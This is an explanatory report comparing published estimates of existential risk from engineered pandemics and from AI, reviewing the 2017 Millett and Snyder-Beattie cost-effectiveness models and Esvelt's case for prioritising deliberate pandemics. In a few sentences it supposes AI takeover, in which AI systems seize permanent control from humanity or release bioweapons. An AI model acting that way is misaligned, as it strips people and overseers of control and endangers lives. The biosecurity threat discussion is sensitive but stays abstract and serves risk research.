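# Engineered pandemics and AI as existential risks: how biosecurity researchers compare them

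## What is being compared, and how large is each risk said to be?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Researchers who study these risks worry most about two human-made dangers, advanced artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, and their published rankings usually put AI first. Some biosecurity researchers reply that engineered pandemics also threaten human survival and get far less effort than they deserve.

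That reply may be about how likely each danger is to end civilisation, or about where one more researcher or one more million dollars would reduce the danger most. The answers can differ, because extra money or effort may still do more good against the smaller risk if few people work on it and the work is likely to succeed. The estimates collected here concern how likely each danger is.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but need not be existential, and writers define the term differently. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, used a loose definition in 2008 that included any serious worldwide threat to human well-being. Later forecasters have mostly required that a tenth of the world's population die within five years, a far larger share than Covid-19 killed.

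An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that people have made or altered, whether it escapes by accident or someone releases it. A deliberate pandemic is one that someone starts on purpose, with either a natural or an engineered pathogen. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humanity. A takeover need not kill everyone, which makes it harder to compare with a pandemic.

Much of the argument about biological risk goes back to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Their 2017 paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, built its own models of the risk and estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing it. Snyder-Beattie later ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, which had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped invent gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through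 wild populations), argues for putting deliberate pandemics first.

### The published estimates

The oldest direct comparison comes from an informal questionnaire at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' median guesses for the chance of human extinction before 2100 from each risk. These were 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for the single biggest engineered pandemic and 0.05% for the single biggest natural one. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology also received 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. For instance, they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

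In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. These estimates are Ord's own considered judgements, and the philosopher David Thorstad has disputed the support for the one for engineered pandemics.

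Many more people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range forecasts. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and could earn money for accuracy and persuasiveness. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts.

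The organisers put the biological questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and asked for no reasoning, because they feared that open discussion of how a pathogen might kill everyone could produce dangerous information. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the final median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. Only seven biorisk experts answered the last survey.

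Snyder-Beattie gave a more recent figure in the 2025 interview, putting the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at "something like 1% to 3%". He gave no estimate for AI, but used a hypothetical 30% chance of extinction from AI to show that biosecurity could still compete if the AI risk were that high. His range covers more than ordinary pandemics, since one of his main worries is mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that most immune systems might fail to recognise. He had once put the chance of extinction from these alone at 1% to 2%, but thought it had fallen to perhaps 0.25% after scientists turned against making them.

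None of three large exercises from 2026 provides comparable estimates for engineered pandemics and AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed only AI risks, and the threshold for catastrophe was as low as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts forecast the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Their medians for 2100 were 5% for one caused by AI and 10% for one from any cause, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same post introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast the same catastrophes. Their combined figures in September were 12.3% and 19%. The dashboard also covers human-caused epidemics, but it grades them by cumulative harm, in deaths or the equivalent in illness and economic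 damage, so those forecasts cannot be compared with the other two.

The ratio in the table is the AI figure divided by the biological one, so a ratio above 1 means AI is the more likely cause. The rows from 2008 to 2022 predate the AI systems now in use.

| Source and date | Who answered | Outcome and time span | Engineered pandemic | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 (history) | Conference participants | Human extinction by 2100 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
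| Same | Same | At least 1 billion dead by 2100 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Same | Same | At least 1 million dead by 2100 | 30% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Ord, 2020 (history) | Ord alone | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% | 10% | 3 |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 (history) | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 |
| Same | Same | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 0.8% | 2.13% | 2.7 |
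| Same | Biorisk experts on pathogens, AI experts on AI | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Same | Same | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 3% | 12% | 4 |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Snyder-Beattie alone | Biological catastrophe that threatens human survival; no end date, roughly a lifetime | 1% to 3% | No estimate | None (10 to 30 on the hypothetical 30%) |
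| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | Not asked | 5% (any cause: 10%) | None |
| AI forecasting dashboard, 2026 | Four AI models | At least 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | No figure on this scale | 12.3% (any cause: 19%) | None |

### How far ahead is AI?

For extinction or existential catastrophe, AI has the higher figure in every row that gives both numbers. Three of the four ratios of AI risk to biological risk are between 2.5 and 3. The superforecasters' ratio is 38 because their biological figure is tiny, though their AI figure is also the lowest in the table. Superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey, which included the pathogen question, had a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI. Using that figure makes the comparison fairer and lowers the ratio to about 22.

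Most of the disagreement is about engineered pandemics. Estimates of the chance of extinction or existential catastrophe vary more than 300-fold for engineered pandemics (0.01% to 3.3%) and about 26-fold for AI (0.38% to 10%).

When the outcome is mass death, the gap usually narrows, and in the 2008 survey it reverses. Participants in that survey thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, and three times as likely to kill a million. The superforecasters' ratio drops from 38 to 2.7. Adding natural pathogens to engineered ones raises their figure for a biological catastrophe to 1.8%, nearly level with AI's 2.13%. The tournament's experts are the exception. Their ratio rises slightly, from 3 to 4, but with seven people on the biological side, that change may mean nothing.

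The threshold matters because the share of catastrophes expected to end in extinction varies widely between the two risks and between groups of forecasters. The superforecasters' answers imply that about one engineered-pathogen catastrophe in 80 would cause extinction, against about one AI catastrophe in six. The biorisk experts' answers imply one in three for engineered pathogens. These fractions are only approximate because they compare medians of separate questions. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about whether isolated groups would survive a pandemic and could rebuild. Snyder-Beattie, who is on the pessimistic side, said that civilisation, like a bicycle, may be very hard to get going again once it loses momentum. He also pointed to pathogens that spread long before anyone notices them, or that persist in the environment.

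The 2026 figures loosely limit the ratio between the two risks of mass death. If the expert panel gives 10% to all catastrophes and 5% to those caused by AI, about five percentage points remain for nuclear war, natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and everything else. The risk from engineered pandemics could at most match the risk from AI, and only if it accounted for the whole remainder. The AI models' forecasts leave about 6.7 points, so the risk from AI would be at least 1.8 times that from engineered pandemics.

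That limit depends on how fast AI develops. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the same expert panel, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress to 2030 is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the share falls to roughly 30%. Engineered pandemics could well account for a larger share than AI in that slower scenario, but the panel was not asked a question that would settle this.

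### Why the rows are not strictly comparable

The estimates define the outcome differently, which affects the two risks unequally. Ord was estimating "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which would include an AI takeover that left billions of people alive under permanent AI control. The tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so the same takeover would not count. A pandemic followed by permanent collapse could also be excluded, but survival without control is a much more central possibility for AI than for disease, so the tournament's extinction figures probably understate how much larger the existential risk from AI is. The 2008 wording tends to overstate that gap, because it compared all deaths caused by AI with deaths from only the single biggest engineered pandemic.

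The categories also overlap. Tournament forecasters listed bioweapons among the ways an AI system might kill people, and Williams suggests that some biorisk experts may have had release by an AI in mind when they answered questions about pathogens. Some deaths may therefore be counted under both risks. In the 2026 panel, the forecasters who gave AI the largest share of the total argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

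The different time spans matter less. Ord's century is about a quarter longer than the tournament's 78 years, which is a small difference compared with the spread in the estimates. In any row that has numbers for both risks, the two estimates also cover the same period.

The estimates depend heavily on who was asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. The figure for superforecasters was 9%. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts who entered were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field. The experts' ratios also divide AI specialists' answers about AI by biorisk specialists' answers about pathogens, so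 no single group made the comparison. The order of the risks seems more reliable than the size of the gap, since Williams reports that every group in the tournament rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear risk. The 2026 panel gave AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts had said 12% four years earlier. AI advanced enormously in those four years, so the drop probably has more to do with who was asked than with any change in the danger.

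The format of a question can also change the answer. Another reader in that discussion pointed to a public survey in which people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, which is plausible, but the tournament had not tested them for it.

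These estimates have no track record behind them because neither kind of catastrophe has ever happened. Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a survey of catastrophic risks for economists, call the research on them more speculative for that reason. Superforecasters' track record comes from questions that resolve within a couple of years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists and superforecasters remained about as far apart after four months of discussion, even with rewards for good arguments.

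The tournament gives some reason to trust the ratios between risks more than the percentages. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear war, which suggests that general optimism or pessimism partly shapes every estimate. Dividing one of a group's estimates by another removes some of that effect. On this evidence, AI is the larger extinction risk, perhaps by a factor of about three, though the superforecasters' estimates imply a much larger factor. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity or less, it is much less certain which risk is larger.

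The tournament also shows that forecasters would not necessarily give more money to the risk they consider larger. Superforecasters put the chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. But they gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

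## What did Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate in 2017, and does it hold up?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked how to divide a biosecurity budget between rare threats that could end humanity and smaller ones such as anthrax letters. They did not compare biology with AI. They concluded that reducing the risk of extinction saves far more life per dollar than reducing smaller threats, even if extinction is very unlikely. That ranking mostly holds up to criticism if future generations count in full. Their very low estimates of the cost per year of life saved are much less reliable, because they depend on guesses about the risk and assume an extremely long human future.

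### Three estimates of the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, so they estimated the chance of extinction in three ways and offered the results only as rough orders of magnitude.

Model 1 uses figures from the 2008 Oxford survey, which give a risk of 0.05% to 2% per century. The low end is the survey's figure for natural pandemics, not a sceptical estimate for engineered ones.

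Model 2 starts from an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research on potentially pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, to get a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They also assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, which puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 0.00016% to 0.008% per century.

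Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past terrorism and wars. These roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism the exponent is 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times as rare (10^0.5). The chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of the attacks on that scale end in extinction, the extinction risk is 0.014% per century.

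The exponent for war is 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would account for a tenth of wars that deadly, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. That gives an extinction risk of 0.005% per century. They used the war and terrorism figures as the two ends of a range, but war and terrorism are separate dangers, and adding the two figures gives about 0.019%.

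The highest estimate across the three models, 2%, is 12,500 times the lowest.

### From a risk to a price

The cost of saving one life-year, meaning one year of one person's life, is:

C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the protection, N is the number of events expected per century, L is the number of life-years lost per event, and R is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes.

For C, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of keeping human and animal health systems worldwide up to minimum international standards for a century. N comes from the three models. For L, they assumed a population of 10 billion would last on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, and rounded the resulting 1.6 × 10^16 life-years down to 10^16. They set R at 1%.

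At the high end of Model 1, the calculation is:

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 life-years × 1%) = $250 billion / 2 trillion life-years = $0.125 per life-year

Spending the same $250 billion is much less cost-effective against what they call a disaster, an attack that happens about once a century and kills 10,000 to 100,000 people. Here they counted 50 life-years per death and assumed that better health systems would prevent 20% of the deaths. For an attack that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, the spending saves a million life-years at $250,000 each. The cost rises to $2.5 million per life-year if the attack would otherwise kill 10,000.

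These results give a life in the distant future the same weight as one today. Governments usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with discount rates of 1% and 5% a year.

| Model | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, no discounting | 1% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
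| 1: the 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| 2: laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| 3: terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries typically consider health spending reasonable if it costs less than $100,000 per healthy year of life. With discounting, only Model 1 of the three stays below that limit. The table implies that the programme breaks even at an extinction risk of roughly 0.015% to 0.026% per century, depending on the discount rate. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% is just below this range, while the biorisk experts' 1% and Ord's 1 in 30 are well above it. The paper's text gives a break-even risk of 0.0001 per year, or about 1% per century, which does not match its own results.

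Millett and Snyder-Beattie said that even the discounted results favour working on the worst cases over small attacks. This is true of attacks that kill a handful of people, where saving a life-year costs at least $25 million, but it is less clear for disasters, because the upper figures for Model 2 are several times higher than $2.5 million.

### How much depends on guesses?

The weakest number in Model 2 is the 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic becomes an existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called it "somewhat arbitrary" and believed it was far too low. Changing it to 1 in 100 would cut the undiscounted cost to between $0.31 and $16. The tournament forecasts described earlier imply much higher chances, about 1 in 80 for superforecasters and 1 in 3 for biorisk experts, but they apply only to pandemics that have already killed a tenth of humanity, while Model 2 includes much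 milder ones. Gryphon's careful work on accident rates does little to make the final estimate more certain, because nobody has comparable evidence on how likely a pandemic is to become an existential catastrophe.

Model 3 relies on a similar guess (one in ten), and on the power law holding for events far larger than any on record. *Can a war cause human extinction?* quotes an estimate by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose own power law gives a war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people, which is higher than the 2017 figure. But *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports that fitting 111 types of statistical distribution to past deaths from war and terrorism produced astronomically low chances of extinction. Similar historical data can give either result, depending on which distribution is fitted.

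Ordinary terrorism may also be a poor guide to extinction risk for a practical reason. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* argues that terrorists could do existential harm only if several rare conditions coincided, which might include extreme technical ability. A group that can kill a thousand people with a chemical weapon is no closer to creating a disease that spreads around the world by itself.

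No direct evidence supports the 1% risk reduction either. The World Bank had estimated that bringing health systems up to standard would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie lowered this to 1% for existential threats because an attacker would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment. If the true figure were 0.1%, every cost in the table would be ten times higher. More targeted spending might reduce the risk by much more. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Snyder-Beattie discussed a plan based on masks, protected buildings, early detection and medical treatments, which his team thought could at least halve the risk.

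A less obvious problem is that the paper never calculates the cost of preventing a global catastrophe, a category it defines as about 100 million deaths. Its own inputs allow a rough estimate. Gryphon thought that laboratory outbreaks of ordinary influenza could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Combining those tolls with Model 2's pandemic rates, 50 life-years per death and a 20% reduction gives a cost of about $390 to $390,000 per life-year. Under Model 2, preventing extinction is still more cost-effective if future generations count in full. With discounting, preventing ordinary pandemics is far more cost-effective and becomes the main reason to fund the programme. In practice one programme would do both, so a government would not have to choose here.

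### How much future is at stake?

The low prices come mainly from the 10^16 life-years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that preventing a biological catastrophe secures this future only if nothing else destroys humanity later. If the total risk of extinction from all causes is r per century, humanity can expect about 1/r more centuries. At 10 billion people, each century contains 10^12 life-years. Cutting the biological risk b by 1% for one century therefore gains:

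10^12 × 0.01 × b / r

With b at 2% and r at 20%, the gain is a billion life-years and the cost rises from $0.125 to $250 per life-year. The low end of Model 1 gives $10,000. (Thorstad's table has $1,000 because it uses 0.5% where the 2017 paper has 0.05%.) Model 3 gives about $35,000 to $100,000, and Model 2 gives about $60,000 to $3.1 million. Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, which save a life-year for roughly $100. If r is only 1%, Model 3 gives $1,800 to $5,000, which is still well above that benchmark.

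The objection also exposes a tension within Model 1 between a high risk now and a very long future, which are compatible only if the risk later falls to a very low level. If humanity faced a 2% risk in every century, it would last about 5,000 years on average, not 1.6 million. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes, in a reply that otherwise rejects Thorstad's argument, that even a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the figure that the Stern Review of climate economics used, would leave less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years.

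Ord defended the paper in the online discussion of *Three mistakes*. He thought it reasonable to give humanity the expected lifespan of a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk stays high. Expected lifespan can be long even if a long future is unlikely. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, and a 1 in 400 chance of matching it would by itself justify the paper's figure. Ord accepted that persistent risk would reduce the benefits from "overwhelming" to "large". He thought a better criticism was that we might distrust any decision that gets most of its value from a few improbable, enormous futures.

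The two sides disagree about whether risk will fall, not about the arithmetic. A one in ten chance of a lasting fall soon after this century would make the undiscounted costs about ten times higher, raising Model 1's range to $1.25 to $50. If such a fall is very unlikely, Thorstad's numbers are closer to the truth.

The estimate also depends on future population. Thorstad cites projections in which birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. At 80 years each, 30 billion lives would contain about 1/4,000 of the life-years the paper assumed. Ord replied that adding such scenarios would not change the average much, because the larger futures account for most of it.

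Even if the future is as valuable as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, extinction may not be the only threat to it. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden argue that preventing some smaller population shocks is worth just as much in their framework as preventing extinction. That would weaken the 2017 paper's case for concentrating on the very worst outcomes, although it would not make preventing extinction less valuable.

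### Are the conservative models too low, or is Ord too high?

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 240 to 670 times the estimates in Model 3 and about 400 to 21,000 times those in Model 2. Only the survey's estimate is close to his. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) repeats two criticisms of the 2017 paper from Part 12. He argues that many of its estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that the paper offers little credible support even for these lower numbers. Gryphon's thousand-page report, for instance, does not mention existential risk, and its largest modelled death toll is 80 million.

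Millett and Snyder-Beattie explained the gap by saying that their conservative models are based on the past and leave out what they considered the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons. The risk could therefore be higher than the models estimate, but the models can't support a figure as high as Ord's.

Thorstad accepts most of Ord's evidence in *The Precipice*, including that laboratories have leaked pathogens, that the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme, and that biotechnology is becoming cheaper. But he argues that none of this shows that anyone could make a disease capable of ending civilisation. He adds that Ord describes the size of the Soviet programme without saying how far it fell short of a militarily useful weapon. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, also says that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released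 sarin gas on the Tokyo subway, wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says that the research record contradicts this.

Readers of Thorstad's post replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 is a poor guide to what people will be able to do in 2085. That is a fair point about the limits of present evidence, but it does not provide an estimate of the risk. Thorstad's claim of a sceptical expert consensus is weaker, since the tournament's few biorisk experts gave a median of 1%. Thorstad's criticism is a good reason not to treat 1 in 30 as an established figure, but it does not show that the true risk is as low as the estimates from Models 2 and 3.

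### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Some people would probably escape any ordinary pandemic. Submarine crews, people in bunkers and uncontacted peoples have little or no contact with other people, and a few people elsewhere might have rare genetic resistance. Very lethal diseases also often spread less well, because they kill or disable their hosts before the hosts can infect many others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged most of these obstacles to extinction. They noted that some diseases are nearly always fatal without treatment and others reach almost every community, but that no known disease combines all the worst traits.

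History gives some support to both sides. European diseases and the disruption that came with them killed 98% of the Western Abenaki, a people of north-eastern North America. A loss on that scale today would still leave about 160 million people. The only mammal confirmed to have gone extinct from disease is a rat on Christmas Island, which is small and remote.

One reply to the survivors objection is that a disease need not kill quickly. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that fatal symptoms of HIV typically appear eight to ten years after infection, and that the virus had circulated for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it. An airborne disease with a similar delay could reach many remote places before anyone knew to isolate them. It would still need some human contact to spread, so the reply is stronger for submarine crews, who come home, than for peoples who avoid all outsiders.

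Isolation would also fail if the pathogen survived in the environment. Fungal infections have driven frog species to extinction partly because the fungi are so widespread in the frogs' surroundings. People in a bunker would eventually have to come out for food, and the pathogen would still be there.

A third possibility is that survivors never rebuild. The historical evidence is mildly reassuring, since the Black Death killed a quarter to a half of the people in affected regions and civilisation recovered. Ord draws the same lesson for global pandemics with similar death rates. Nobody knows whether civilisation would recover if 95% of people died everywhere at once.

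Mirror bacteria are the strongest answer to the survivors objection because they could both spread through the environment and damage the food supply. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, so immune systems might fail to detect it. It might infect people, other animals and plants, and persist in soil. Snyder-Beattie compared the result to everyone living without a working immune system. Antibiotics might help individuals, but he estimated that even the entire US output, including antibiotics for farm animals, would protect only about a tenth of the country's population.

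Much of this is uncertain. Mirror bacteria could use only some of the nutrients available to ordinary bacteria. They also could not swap genes with ordinary bacteria, so they would adapt to new environments more slowly. But the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack or digest them. Snyder-Beattie expected traces of mirror bacteria to spread widely without taking over whole ecosystems. Some bacterial diseases of plants take more than a year to cross an orchard, though insects and human travel could speed up the spread. He put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10%, but not necessarily above 80%.

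Scientists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria studied the danger and then led a campaign against making them. Snyder-Beattie thought this had cut the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria by a factor of two to four, from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%. A reduction of that size would leave a risk of between 0.25% and 1%, so his figure is the most optimistic in the range. Even 0.25% is about 18 times the highest figure in Model 3, which did not consider mirror bacteria.

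In 2026 mirror bacteria remain hypothetical. Some scientists estimate that making one would cost around $500 million, while Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons. The cost could fall as related research advances, so a taboo on only the final step of making a complete organism may not be enough. When Snyder-Beattie spoke in 2025, nearly all the scientists in the field opposed making mirror bacteria, but they had not agreed on how far short of that research should stop.

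## Why does Kevin Esvelt put deliberate pandemics first, and does AI strengthen his case?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based most of their estimates on past accidents, attacks and wars. Kevin Esvelt thinks that record is a poor guide to deliberate pandemics, because biology is advancing so fast that thousands of people may soon be able to start one, which almost nobody could do before. He argues convincingly that the risk is growing, but his case is much weaker on how large it is, since the only attack rate he offers is based on one man, and he mostly fears a collapse of civilisation from which people might recover. AI probably strengthens his case, but the best laboratory evidence on how much is already out of date.

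Esvelt puts deliberate pandemics first among biological dangers. In his December 2021 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, he said that efforts to identify which viruses could cause pandemics posed a greater immediate security risk than anything else in the life sciences. He does not appear to have ranked pandemics against an AI takeover in public. He came closest in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he challenged researchers who are trying to stop AI from killing us to make sure that AI also stops us from wiping ourselves out. He sees AI as the long-run solution because he finds it easier to imagine trustworthy machines than a world in which everyone who could start a pandemic is trustworthy.

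### The argument

Esvelt said in that interview that natural pandemics are accidents and that evolution cannot look for human weak points. An attacker can study our defences, choose something that defeats them and start several outbreaks at once. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (2026), he writes that vaccines usually work against "blind evolution", but he expects them to fail against a competent attacker who can design around them.

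Such an attacker would not need a weapons factory. Older biological weapons work only in bulk, sprayed over a city, and Aum Shinrikyo failed at this despite plenty of money and a trained virologist. Esvelt thinks even a successful attack of that kind would kill perhaps 100,000 people. A contagious pathogen spreads on its own after the first few infections, so the damage hardly depends on how much of it an attacker can make.

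The number of people with the necessary skills is also growing. Scientists first built an infectious virus from chemically made DNA in the early 2000s, at great expense. By 2021 the price of synthetic genes had fallen about a thousandfold, and virologists were publishing detailed instructions to help their colleagues. Esvelt estimates that 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest ones.

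Very few people would want to cause a pandemic. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) calls those who might "zealots". His main examples are Seiichi Endo, who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons work, and Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed people with letter bombs because he wanted to bring down industrial society. Powerful states have little use for a weapon they cannot aim. Rogue states and extremists might want one to threaten others, which gives them reasons to hold back, but zealots want to use it. Esvelt guesses that there are more than a thousand zealots and that most could not do original research.

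They would therefore depend on other people's discoveries, which Esvelt wants governments to address first. Scientists who hope to prevent natural pandemics search for animal viruses that might cause one and publish what they find. If somebody warns that a worse pathogen is possible and others disagree, testing the claim can get a researcher published in a leading journal. Esvelt expects well-meaning scientists to learn in this way how to build agents that could bring down civilisation.

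That had not happened by 2023. Esvelt said he was "not super worried today", because nobody publicly knew of a virus that was likely to cause a new pandemic. People already had some immunity to the known candidates, or governments had vaccines for them. He still thought it absurd not to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If a virus had only a 5% chance of starting a pandemic that killed 20 million people, each attempt to release it would kill a million people on average.

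### How good are his numbers?

The figure of 30,000 comes from a string of rough assumptions. US universities award about 125 doctorates in virology a year. Esvelt assumes that three times as many graduates in related fields have the skills, which makes 500, and that the United States trains a third of the world's total, which makes 1,500. With careers of 20 years:

1,500 × 20 = 30,000

In his 2021 testimony, Esvelt used a different method. He started with two million people with doctorates, assumed that one in 20 had the basic training and that one in 20 of those was good enough, and got 5,000. Neither count includes students or technicians, and nobody has tested how many of these people would succeed. Esvelt also thinks the number falls to a few thousand for harder viruses and a couple of hundred for the hardest. But his argument requires only that thousands of people be capable, and both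 methods produce estimates that high.

The evidence about intent is much thinner. Esvelt counts Endo as one would-be attacker in the 50 years since scientists learned to splice genes, which gives a rate of 2% a year. He compares this with five pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than a million people, or one every 33 years. (Five in 134 years is closer to one every 27. He seems to have divided by the four gaps between them.)

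If would-be attackers appear at random and at a steady rate, their number in any 50 years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Observing one in 50 years is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate of between 0.05% and 11% a year. The same method gives 1.2% to 8.7% a year for severe natural pandemics. This range falls entirely within the first, so these counts cannot show whether would-be attackers or severe natural pandemics are more common.

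Endo also never caused a pandemic. The 2% is a yearly rate of people who might try, so we have to multiply it by their chance of success to get a rate of successful attacks. If one in ten succeeded, there would be a 0.2% chance of a deliberate pandemic each year. Nobody is known to have started one in those 50 years, but a rate as high as 6% a year could still produce 50 years without one. Esvelt argues that the rate is rising as more people acquire the skills. This is plausible, but a single case can't confirm it.

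His figures better support a narrower conclusion, that scientists should not publish which animal viruses could cause pandemics. Suppose there are 100 such viruses. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the next natural pandemic, so identifying one helps against a risk of about 0.03% a year (3% divided by 100). An attacker could use whichever one scientists had identified. At 2% a year, misuse is about 66 times as likely as the natural pandemic the research was meant to prevent. Even at 0.05% a year, misuse is slightly more likely if attackers usually succeed.

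This argument gets weaker as scientists identify more viruses, because a complete list would certainly include the virus that causes the next natural pandemic. Esvelt replies that a long list would also let one person start many pandemics at once. He adds that knowing the virus in advance saves little time in designing a vaccine, since Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in less than two days.

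### Wildfire, stealth and physical defences

Esvelt describes two kinds of pandemic that could bring down civilisation. A "wildfire" pandemic is so contagious and deadly that essential workers die or refuse to leave home, and food, water and power supplies and law enforcement then fail. A "stealth" pandemic spreads for years without obvious symptoms, like an airborne HIV, and infects almost everyone before the first victims fall seriously ill.

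He prefers physical defences to medical ones, because a filter works whatever genes a pathogen has. Against wildfire, he wants essential workers to have powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask. He estimates that the United States would need them for about 20 million people:

20 million × $1,000 = $20 billion

Including medical and care staff would raise the number of workers to about 50 million and the cost to $50 billion. Esvelt thinks a better design could cost less than $250, which would reduce the $20 billion to $5 billion. These sums cover buying the equipment for one country, but not storage, maintenance or training.

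To catch a stealth pandemic, laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft toilets and look for anything growing exponentially, as a spreading pathogen must, however well it was disguised. Esvelt thought that less than $1 billion a year would probably pay for a system that could detect an infection in one air traveller in 1,000. Persuading people to act while almost everyone felt healthy might be harder. Most of the policy specialists he had asked doubted that an elected government would take serious action, even if scientists were convinced. Germicidal lamps could slow both kinds of pandemic, but he thought they were one or two decades from wide use.

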